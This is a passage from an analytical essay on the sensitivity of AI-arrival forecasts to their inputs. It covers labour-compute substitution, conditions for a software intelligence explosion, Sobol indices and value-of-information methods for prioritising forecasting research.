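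Halperin then turned off algorithmic progress, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045 through growth in computing power alone. In Kwa's model, the elasticity affects the date only by changing the pace of algorithmic progress. A bottleneck that stopped all algorithmic progress could therefore delay Kwa's median by at most about 13 years, and one that only slowed it would cause a shorter delay.

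### How far the ratio can move

Kwa gave another reason not to worry about the elasticity. In his model, the ratio of labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant years, and it hardly changes in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034. In the midpoint run, labour per remaining task grows about 700-fold by early 2033 and computing power grows almost 300-fold, so the ratio rises less than threefold. Even with the fastest automation in the table above, the ratio rises about 30-fold.

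The elasticity matters more as the ratio gets further from where it started. With computing fixed and a labour share of 0.235, the middle of Kwa's range, extra labour would multiply research effort as follows:

| Increase in labour relative to computing | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100-fold | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 26 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

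The three versions give nearly the same result for a tenfold change in the ratio. For a hundredfold change, the largest result is less than twice the smallest. The results differ greatly only when the ratio changes far more than it does in any of Kwa's runs.

Lifland answered that Kwa's bound on the ratio does not hold in the AI Futures Model, because that model allows full automation of coding. In Kwa's model some tasks always need people, so going from 37.5% to 99% automation can multiply labour per remaining task by only about 60. Once AI can do every task, the supply of labour depends on the number and speed of AIs, and it can grow by many orders of magnitude while the stock of chips barely changes. Lifland accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation for Kwa's model, where labour can't grow this way.

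So a forecaster can mostly ignore the elasticity when estimating the date of 99% automation, but not when estimating how soon superintelligence would follow.

### Whether software progress can run away

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress that sustains itself without more computing power. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they improve the software further. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that this could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months of fully automating AI R&D. The two main obstacles they named are that a fixed supply of computing power limits the number of experiments and that each new generation of AI may take months to train.

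Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when the process would sustain itself. They assumed that AI can fully replace human researchers and that computing power stays fixed. The result depends on the parallelisation penalty λ and the difficulty of finding new ideas, β:

| Elasticity between labour and computing | Condition for an explosion |
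|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ / β is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | labour share × λ / β is above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if better software makes further ideas easier to find. Whitfill and Wu considered it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

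Under Cobb-Douglas, whether an explosion follows depends heavily on the labour share. λ / β is about 0.96 using Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, with software efficiency tripling each year and computing's share of returns at two thirds. Multiplying that by the labour share of one third gives 0.32, far too little for an explosion. Kwa's midpoint values also give about 0.33, but with a labour share of 70% they would give 0.97, just below the threshold. A change in the labour share that moves the date of 99% automation by six months could therefore nearly determine whether an explosion follows.

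These returns are also uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that existing estimates describe the efficiency of training AI, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the efficiency of running it. Nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and running AI.

### Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI argued that AI research probably resembles other production, where labour and capital are complements. Oberfield and Raval (2014) found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 in American manufacturing, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that there was no good estimate for AI research.

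Davidson quoted this argument and answered it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He translated each value of ρ into a maximum speed, meaning how many times faster software could improve if AI researchers were unlimited but computing power stayed the same. He assumed that labour and computing each had a share of one half. The maximum falls sharply if computing has a larger share:

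| ρ | Maximum speed, computing share 50% | Computing share 59% (OpenAI's 2024 spending) | Computing share 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 14 | 8 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 34 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 202 | 58 |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15. He thought a maximum speed below 10 was implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he rejected nearly all of that range for AI research. With unlimited AI researchers, a lab could optimise every part of its software, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, whereas a washing machine factory has no comparable opportunities.

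A commenter made a similar point with the reverse case, a world with today's researchers but only an abacus to compute with. If ρ were strongly negative, giving those researchers modern chips could speed up AI progress only about fourfold, which seems absurd.

Davidson also doubted that economic estimates apply to such large changes. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

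Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones. One possible explanation, which Davidson took from Jones, is that firms eventually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have. AI researchers that think very quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks, whereas firms need years.

Davidson's most important objections concern experiments. He argues that research needs computing only to run experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replied that the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so algorithmic progress should have slowed if they were a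 bottleneck. He added that developers need only one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck, such as extrapolating from small experiments or building better tools around existing models.

He concluded that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that a compute bottleneck in this range would probably slow an intelligence explosion only in its late stages. He put the chance of effective compute growing by at least 5 orders of magnitude within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%.

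The bottleneck might limit research earlier than he suggests. With equal shares, his formula implies that a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only 10-fold at ρ = −0.2. His judgement about maximum speeds also depends on the equal shares. If computing has a share of two thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a maximum speedup of 8-fold, which he would consider too low. He would then have to accept a lower maximum or move ρ closer to zero. He has good reasons to doubt economists' estimates, but his own range then rests mainly on intuitions about a situation that nobody has observed.

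### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first direct estimate of σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how much computing the companies used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a company minimises its costs, then

log(computing / labour) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of computing)

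A σ of 2 means that when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing, the company uses about 2% more computing per employee.

They estimated this equation in two ways. The baseline version treats raw computing power as the research input. The frontier version uses the number of experiments that a company could run at the scale of its largest models, so it also controls for the amount of training compute. The estimates have opposite implications:

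| Data used | σ, baseline version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

If σ were 2.58, labour and computing could easily replace each other, and an explosion would be plausible. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean almost no substitution.

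The two versions differ because computing got much cheaper compared with wages, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a single experiment at the frontier rose faster than wages.

Whitfill and Wu say that each version gives similar results in every check, but their baseline estimate falls to 0.89 when they measure the price of computing differently. An explosion becomes implausible below 1, although 0.89 is close enough to 1 that the data are consistent with Cobb-Douglas.

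The data on research computing are an even bigger problem. The study had figures only for OpenAI in 2024, so it assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the frontier version. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the frontier version's very close fit to the data is partly built in. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The exact ratio of research to training computing wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

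Whitfill has since suggested that σ may change as the industry grows. Whitfill notes that if σ starts above 1 and later falls below it, an explosion could begin and then fizzle out. Even a precise single estimate from the past would not show such a change.

### Newer work

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill, Wu and Halperin, calls the 2025 estimates inconclusive. It examines how much a given improvement in AI raises research output, whatever the bottlenecks, rather than choosing a value of σ. It measures improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By its rough calculation, progress would sustain itself if each point raised research output by at least 15%.

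The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up after about 16 points of progress since early 2025, which is a gain of only 9% per point even at face value. This 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest points may have been worth more. As AI labour became abundant, a shortage of computing for experiments would lower the gain per point, and σ determines how quickly.

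In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found a software explosion in 49% of simulated cases. His model covers a different use of computing, running AI researchers, and leaves out the computing needed for experiments. An explosion requires two returns to be above 1. One measures how quickly research makes AI cheaper to run, and the other how quickly it reduces the share of tasks that need people. His central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, but both have wide ranges that extend below 1.

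The elasticity in Tadepalli's model, 0.61, is between tasks. It affects only the return tied to the tasks people still do, and even with no substitution that return would be about 1.3 if his other estimates stayed the same. The cost of running AI is a more likely obstacle to an explosion. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all his other inputs would remove 24%.

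Adding experiments to his model would make an explosion less likely. If labour and computing for experiments combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and labour's share is 41%, as at OpenAI, the return falls from 1.07 to 0.44. So at the central estimates, an explosion would require either a much higher labour share or labour that can replace experiments more easily than Cobb-Douglas allows.

Better estimates of σ would require companies to vary the two inputs separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, with AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

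## Why these inputs barely move the date, and when they would

The small swings have different causes, and each depends on a condition that could fail:

| Input | Range tried | Shift in date | Main reason | When the shift would be larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | Doubling every 2 to 3.5 years | 6 months | Small share of total growth | Spending and algorithms both slow down (8 years) |
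| Weights on the biological anchors | Ten points moved to a neighbouring anchor | Up to 1.5 years | Overlapping distributions | Weight moves to or from the most demanding anchors |
| Compute to run a human-level AI | Up to 1,000 times Davidson's central estimate | Almost none | Slack | Training takes about 10³¹ FLOP or less, or longer thinking uses up the spare capacity |
| Parallelisation penalty, λ | 0.7 to 0.4 | 1 to 2.5 years | Refitting to past growth | Research input suddenly grows much faster |
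| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −2 to −0.5 | 1 to 2 years | Effect arrives late | The last tasks take long to automate and extra labour helps little |
| Labour's share of research returns | 0.12 to 0.35 | 2 or 3 months | Labour and computing grow at similar rates | One of them stops growing |
| Substitution between labour and computing | Cobb-Douglas to none | 3 to 19 months | Labour and computing grow at similar rates | AI can do every research task |

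Kwa tested inputs differently, by removing 25 of them. Removing an input amounts to fixing it at one value, so getting a similar date doesn't show that other values would also give that date. One of the inputs he removed, the doubling difficulty growth factor, can move the arrival date of coding automation by 21 years.

### Shortfall and speed

A simple calculation connects most of these cases. Suppose that changing an input leaves developers s OOMs short of the training requirement on the date when they would otherwise have met it. If effective compute then grows by g OOMs a year, they need a further

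delay = s / g

The delay is short if the shortfall is small or if developers are closing it quickly.

Hardware causes a small shortfall because it supplies a small share of growth. The two forecasts in the table differ by about 0.065 OOMs a year. After 7.6 years the gap is 0.5 OOMs, which developers close in six months at about 1 OOM a year. If fast growth ends after seven years, the gap is slightly larger, at 0.6 OOMs, but the delay is 2.7 years because growth has slowed to 0.22 OOMs a year.

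Moving weight between overlapping anchors changes the compute requirement itself, usually by half an order of magnitude or less. When the parallelisation penalty changes, refitting the model makes every forecast start at the same pace, so a shortfall builds up only once research input speeds up.

Substitution between tasks strongly affects the pace of research only once AI has automated a good part of the work. Little time then remains for a shortfall to build up, and growth is fastest in those years. The labour share causes almost no shortfall as long as labour and computing grow at similar rates.

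Slack is the riskiest of these reasons to rely on. In Davidson's central case, the compute needed to run each AI can rise by 3 OOMs without delaying anything, but every further OOM adds delay. A test that stops at 2 OOMs would show no effect.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A swing covers only the values the modeller tries, as the AI Futures Project learned in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive set, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

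When the forecasters kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of reaching that milestone before 2029 at 50%. So a combination of inputs that the model had almost excluded brought the date forward by nearly two years. They could not tell whether the ranges of particular inputs or the structure of the model had misled them. They also got later dates when they kept only the runs that matched an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

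Whether a range is narrow also depends on how the model uses the input. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model, estimates how much compute it would take to train a language model to write scientific papers that readers can't distinguish from a scientist's. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* found that requiring ten papers' worth of convincing text instead of one moved this model's median date from 2033 to 2057.

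Under the scaling law that the Direct Approach uses, the measured difference between AI and human text is inversely proportional to about the 0.15 power of training compute. Making the difference ten times smaller therefore takes about 6.5 more OOMs of compute. The 24-year delay is about 3.7 years per OOM, which is not much more than in Bio Anchors.

The model's other uncertain input is how much more text people need than an ideal judge to recognise the AI's writing. Convergence Analysis got a median of 2039 by assuming somewhat better human judges and 2076 by assuming much better ones. Assuming worse judges never brought the median earlier than 2025, because the model excludes training requirements that existing systems had already met. Someone who tested only worse judges would have concluded that the input hardly mattered.

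### Interactions between inputs

Changing one input at a time misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together. In his note for METR, Kwa wrote that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research. Tests of either input alone can't show how late the date would be if both were unfavourable.

Changing one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) shows this with geometry. If each input's range is one side of a cube, every point in a one-at-a-time test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With eight inputs it fills 1.6% of the cube, and with ten only 0.25%. This doesn't matter if the inputs' effects simply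 add up, but a one-at-a-time test can't show whether they do.

The labour share provides a simple example. Suppose that the gap is 8 OOMs, that effective compute grows at the weighted average of the growth rates of labour and computing, and that labour grows by 1 OOM a year. If a is the labour share, then

wait = 8 / (a × 1 + (1 − a) × computing growth)

Let a be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and let computing grow by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 OOMs a year, with all nine combinations equally likely. The waits in years are:

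| Labour share | Computing grows by 0.5 | Computing grows by 1 | Computing grows by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

If computing grows by 1 OOM a year by default, a one-at-a-time test of the labour share covers only the middle column, where the wait is always 8 years, so the swing is zero. But if computing grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, raising the labour share from 0.2 to 0.8 shortens the wait by 4.4 years. If it grows by 1.5 OOMs a year, the same change lengthens the wait by 1.6 years.

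Randomly sampling the growth of computing power doesn't solve the problem if the modeller looks only at medians, because the median wait is 8 years in every row. Kwa plotted medians in his sensitivity analysis. He also used the same path for computing power in every run, so his test of the labour share could not have detected this interaction.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed the approach in 1993, and Toshimitsu Homma and Saltelli introduced the total index in 1996. Let Y be the arrival date, Xᵢ one input and X₋ᵢ all the others. V means variance and E means average. The first-order index is

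Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

To calculate the index, the modeller fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the date over all the other inputs, and repeats this for each value of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the date. This is the share of the variance that a forecaster could expect to remove by learning the true value of Xᵢ.

The total index reverses the procedure:

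Tᵢ = E(V(Y | X₋ᵢ)) / V(Y)

To find the total index of an input Xᵢ, the modeller fixes every other input, measures how much the date still varies, and averages the result over all settings of those other inputs. The index therefore includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ.

In the example, the total variance is 4.74. The row averages are 9.0, 8.4 and 8.1 years, and their variance is 0.16, so the first-order index of the labour share is 0.16/4.74, or 3%. The variances within the three columns are 3.34, 0 and 0.41, which average 1.25, so the labour share's total index is 1.25/4.74, or 26%.

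| Input | One-at-a-time swing | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0 years | 3% | 26% |
| Growth of computing | 4.3 years | 74% | 97% |

When inputs are independent, a modeller can fix one at any value in its range only if its total index is close to zero. Saltelli and colleagues give this rule in *Global Sensitivity Analysis: The Primer* (2008). A low first-order index isn't enough. The labour share's is 3%, but a modeller who fixed it for that reason would lose about a quarter of the variance.

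Saltelli's standard method estimates both indices for all k inputs with N × (k + 2) model runs, where N is often around a thousand. A model with eight inputs would need about 10,000 runs, and one with 33 about 35,000. Timeline models run quickly enough for this to be practical, and the inputs in the comparison table would be good candidates to analyze this way.

Runs in which AI arrives extremely late or never can dominate the variance of the arrival date or make it undefined. In the Direct Approach, for example, the chance of arrival by 2100 was only 79%. A forecaster can avoid this by measuring whether AI arrives before a chosen year instead of when it arrives.

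### Inputs that move together

The three sources of growth in effective compute could slow down for a common reason. If investors lost confidence in AI, for example, developers would spend less on training runs, chip research and new algorithms. At the late-2026 rates, closing a gap of 8 OOMs takes 6.7 years. If each source slowed by a third, the delays would be:

| Source that slows by a third | Delay |
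|---|---|
| Spending | 1.2 years |
| Hardware | 0.3 years |
| Algorithms | 1.0 year |
| All three | 3.4 years |

The separate delays add up to only 2.6 years. News that hardware progress had slowed could also matter more than hardware's own four-month delay suggests, because it might be a sign that the other sources had slowed too.

Some combinations of inputs are impossible, such as a low training requirement with a wide effective FLOP gap in Davidson's model. According to Open Philanthropy, excluding such combinations lowered the median gap in his Monte Carlo from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3, which shortened takeoff from about five years to four.

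The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also asked for the correlation between each input and the arrival date across all the Monte Carlo runs. This correlation would also reflect what one input's value implies about the others, which matters to someone deciding how to react to new evidence.

Correlation also makes the rule for fixing inputs less reliable. If two inputs always move together, fixing one determines the other, so both can have a total index of zero even though they jointly control the date. The modeller should then test them as a group.

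### Inputs that the models leave out

A sensitivity analysis can't measure the effect of an input that the model leaves out, and training data is the usual example. Davidson's model treats software and compute as inputs to AI development but omits data and training environments, and Open Philanthropy lists the omission of data among the model's limitations. Data therefore has a swing and a total Sobol index of zero in any test of that model.

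A shortage of data could delay arrival by years. Under the Chinchilla result, the best amount of data grows as the square root of training compute, so a run with 4 OOMs more physical compute should use 2 OOMs more data. At the recent growth rate of 0.7 OOMs a year, developers would have the compute in 5.7 years. If the supply of useful data grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, they would have enough data in four years, and data would cause no delay. If it grew by only 0.2 OOMs a year, they would need ten years, a delay of roughly four years. Leaving data out of a model therefore amounts to assuming that the supply grows by at least 0.35 OOMs a year, or that better algorithms make up for any shortage.

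Lifland accounted for the omission by adding time to the AI Futures Model's output. This is reasonable, but he chose the size of the adjustment by judgement, and the model's sensitivity analysis doesn't include it.

The reviewer of Davidson's report also found that the model has no input for the delay between inventing a software improvement and using it, although software progress can run away only if that delay shrinks towards zero. The reviewer also objected that the tradeoff between training compute and thinking time was switched off in the model, even though the results were very sensitive to it.

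Modellers can also overlook numbers they treat as known. The interactive version of the Direct Approach doesn't let users change the coefficients of the scaling law. Epoch AI later found errors in DeepMind's published coefficients. When Convergence Analysis put Epoch's corrected ones into a separate version of the code, the median moved from 2054 to 2044, although nobody had listed the coefficients among the main uncertainties.

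Similar results from several models are therefore weak evidence that an input is unimportant when they all leave it out or treat it the same way. All the models in the comparison table measure AI progress by effective compute. If developers found a new method that this measure can't capture, none of the tests described so far would show its effect.

### How much two years matters now

Two years made little difference to forecasts that put advanced AI decades away, but it is a large part of the wait in newer forecasts:

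| Forecast and milestone | Made in | Forecast date | Wait | Two years as a share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors: transformative AI | 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | 7% |
| Full Takeoff Model: all cognitive tasks | 2023 | 2043 | 20 years | 10% |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs: coding automation | December 2025 | late 2030 | 5 years | 40% |
| Kwa's model: 99% of AI research | February 2026 | late 2032 | 7 years | 30% |
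| AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | about 1 year | more than the whole wait |

In the last forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development. They supported the forecast with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their largest single source of evidence was METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. By their account, METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were between 1.3-fold and 3-fold.

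As the remaining gap shrinks, the effect of the hardware forecast on the date shrinks in proportion to the wait. At late-2026 growth rates, the two hardware forecasts in the comparison table give dates five months apart if the gap is 8 OOMs, but only about five weeks apart if it is 2 OOMs. An error of one OOM in the training requirement, however, moves the date by about ten months in both cases, which is an eighth of the wait with the larger gap and half with the smaller one.

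Disagreements about time horizons also matter more when the wait is short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with the best public models at up to 27 hours. At that pace, horizons would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about 22 months. METR's figures are for 50% success, but Kokotajlo's one-year requirement for the Automated Coder is for 80%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, meeting his requirement would take about eight months more.

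Suppose someone accepts the doubling time but disagrees about the current level or the level required. Each factor of two is then worth 3.6 months:

| Disagreement | Factor | Shift in date | Share of a 22-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the tasks take people | 2.3 | 4 months | 19% |
| Whether coding automation requires 1 or 3 years | 3 | 6 months | 25% |
| Benchmark extrapolations or real work at OpenAI | 33 | 18 months | 81% |
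| Whether coding automation requires 1 or 125 years | 125 | 25 months | 112% |

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

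The factor of 33 comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared horizons at 80% success. Even that difference would delay the date by only a year and a half if horizons for real work doubled as fast as those on benchmarks. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If horizons for real work took twice as long to double, the wait would double too, in addition to the delay from starting at a lower level.

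The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a trend fitted to the earlier period could overstate the pace of progress. This matters less for the latest results, since the best horizon had reached about an hour by March 2025.

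Several of the reasons these inputs barely move the date have also weakened since Davidson published his model. Going by METR's figures, AI may already have automated a fifth of research at Anthropic, so most of the remaining wait could fall in the period when substitution between tasks matters. There is also less spare computing for running AI. But hardware's small share of growth will remain a reason for as long as spending and algorithms keep growing quickly.

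Research labour and computing may no longer be growing at similar rates. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI had accelerated the growth of labour, while the growth of computing had not accelerated. He concluded that a roughly twofold speed-up ruled out the strongest bottlenecks some economists had proposed, but that a shortage of computing could still slow research later.

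The production function from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this rules out. If computing has a 59% share of the returns, as OpenAI's 2024 spending implies, a ρ of −1 limits the speed-up from unlimited labour to 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up that large to AI, so values below −1 now look unlikely unless extra computing caused part of that speed-up. Most of the economists' range, from −1.2 to −0.15, is still possible. At −0.4 the limit would be 4-fold, and research at Anthropic could approach that limit before AI has automated all of the work.

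## Which disputes are worth settling

Learning an input's true value is useful only if some possible answer would change what somebody does. A planner can therefore gain a lot from learning the value of an input that moves the arrival date by one year, and nothing from one that moves it by ten.

### The value of knowing one input

Health researchers use value of information methods to decide which studies to fund, and the same methods work for AI forecasts. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, start from a set of possible actions. Each action a has a net benefit NBₐ, which is its benefit minus its cost. If φ is an uncertain input and E means average, then

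value of knowing φ = E[maxₐ E(NBₐ | φ)] − maxₐ E(NBₐ)

To calculate the first term, the planner finds the best action for each value φ might have and averages the results. The second term is the expected result of the best action chosen without knowing φ. If the same action is best for every possible value of φ, the two terms are equal and learning φ has no value to the planner.

Someone who just wants an accurate date only has to choose which date to report. Jackson and colleagues show that if the harm from an error grows with its square, the value of knowing an input is the expected reduction in the forecast's variance. That reduction equals the input's first-order Sobol index multiplied by the total variance. Ranking inputs by their effect on the date therefore suits a forecaster, but it can mislead someone who is making a plan.

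### A project with a deadline

Suppose an organisation is considering a $60 million safety project. The project is worth $100 million if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise. The organisation's model gives an average arrival date of the start of 2035, but two inputs are uncertain. One has a one-year swing, so it moves the date by six months either way, and the other has a ten-year swing, so it moves the date by five years either way. If each input is equally likely to be at its low or high end, there are four equally likely arrival dates: mid-2029, mid-2030, mid-2039 and mid-2040.

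A project that finishes at the start of 2033 is in time for two of the four dates. Its expected benefit is $50 million, less than it costs, so the organisation shouldn't start it without knowing more. Learning the ten-year input would change that decision half the time. If AI is coming late, the project is sure to succeed and gains $40 million after costs, so learning this input is worth $20 million on average. Learning the one-year input is worth nothing, because the chance of success stays at 50% either way.

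The values change with the finishing date:

| Project finishes at the start of | Chance of success | Best choice without more information | Value of knowing the one-year input | Value of knowing the ten-year input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100% | Start, gain $40 million | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 75% | Start, gain $15 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2033 | 50% | Don't start | 0 | $20 million |

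For the project that finishes in 2030, settling either input is equally useful. The project fails only if both inputs are at their early ends, so learning that either one is at its early end lowers the chance of success to 50% and makes the project not worth starting. For the project that finishes in 2028, settling even the ten-year input is of no use because every possible arrival date is late enough for the project to succeed.

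*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* gives three reasons why an input can be valuable to know: how uncertain the input is, how much it affects the net benefit, and how uncertain the decision is. A swing in the arrival date combines the first two but leaves out the uncertainty of the decision.

Real forecasts spread the arrival date over many years, so a small swing in the date changes the chance of success more gradually. If the chance of arrival is about 10% in each year around the finishing date, a one-year swing changes the chance of success by 10 percentage points, say from 55% to 65%. The project breaks even at 60%, so knowing the input would be worth $2.5 million to an organisation that had estimated the chance at exactly 60%, and nothing to one that had estimated 80%. The two hardware forecasts from earlier sections give dates about five months apart,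 so choosing between them would change the chance by only about four points.

### The cost of an answer

Most studies give imperfect answers. Jackson and colleagues account for this by working out what the planner would do after each possible result, and then subtracting the cost of the study. Suppose a study of the ten-year input is right 80% of the time. For the project that finishes in 2033, a result pointing to late arrival raises the chance of success to 80% and the expected gain to $20 million. The organisation gets this result half the time, so the study is worth $10 million before its cost. A study that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would only bring the project to break-even.

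Other studies may not give an answer at all. If a study has a chance p of settling the question, then

net value of the study = p × value of knowing the input − cost

A $2 million study with a 5% chance of settling the ten-year input would lose $1 million on average for the project that finishes in 2033. A $1 million study with an 80% chance of settling the one-year input would gain $3 million on average for the project that finishes in 2030. An important input may therefore deserve less effort than a moderately important one that is easier to measure.

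Cotra's effective horizon length is an important input that is difficult to measure. Her plausible values span about 8 orders of magnitude, and it is hard to see how anyone could find the true value before training a transformative AI system. The speed-up that AI gives programmers today has a smaller effect on arrival dates, but AI companies can measure it with their own staff, and their results would become outdated only because the speed-up keeps growing.

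An answer can also come too late. If the organisation waits a year to learn the value of the one-year input, the project that would have finished at the start of 2030 finishes at the start of 2031, after both of the early arrival dates. Its chance of success falls to 50% whatever the study finds, so waiting turns a project worth $15 million into one not worth starting. This problem gets worse as forecast arrival dates get closer. Anyone who accepts the November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would gain little from a two-year study of the inputs.

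One study can inform many decisions. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision affects. A public estimate of algorithmic progress could similarly be worth more than any single organisation would pay for it.

### What moved the Full Takeoff Model

John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model provides a real test of which inputs deserved attention. The original interactive version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Crox raised this to about 12-fold, because Epoch AI had found that training runs used four to five times as much physical computation each year and that algorithms became about three times as efficient. He also lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. The two changes had these effects:

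| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

His headline date of about 2030 is an average over three scenarios. The aggressive one gave 2026, the central one 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one 2035.

Faster growth explains only five or six years of the change in the arrival date, and the lower requirement would have brought the date forward by eight years on its own, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the new date to the growth rates alone. To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's figures for how much more effective compute it takes to go from there to 100%, rather than reweighting biological anchors.

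That estimate was rough, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. By Davidson's figures, going from 1% to 20% takes 2 OOMs. If each OOM multiplies the percentage by the same factor, the choice between 1% and 10% changes the requirement by about 1.5 OOMs, or less than a year and a half of growth at the new rate. Making a rough estimate of what AI could already do therefore improved the forecast more than refining that estimate would have.

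The error in the estimate of algorithmic progress was also easy to reduce. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Her main source covered six image classifiers. By 2019, the best of them matched the original 2012 system's performance with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built.

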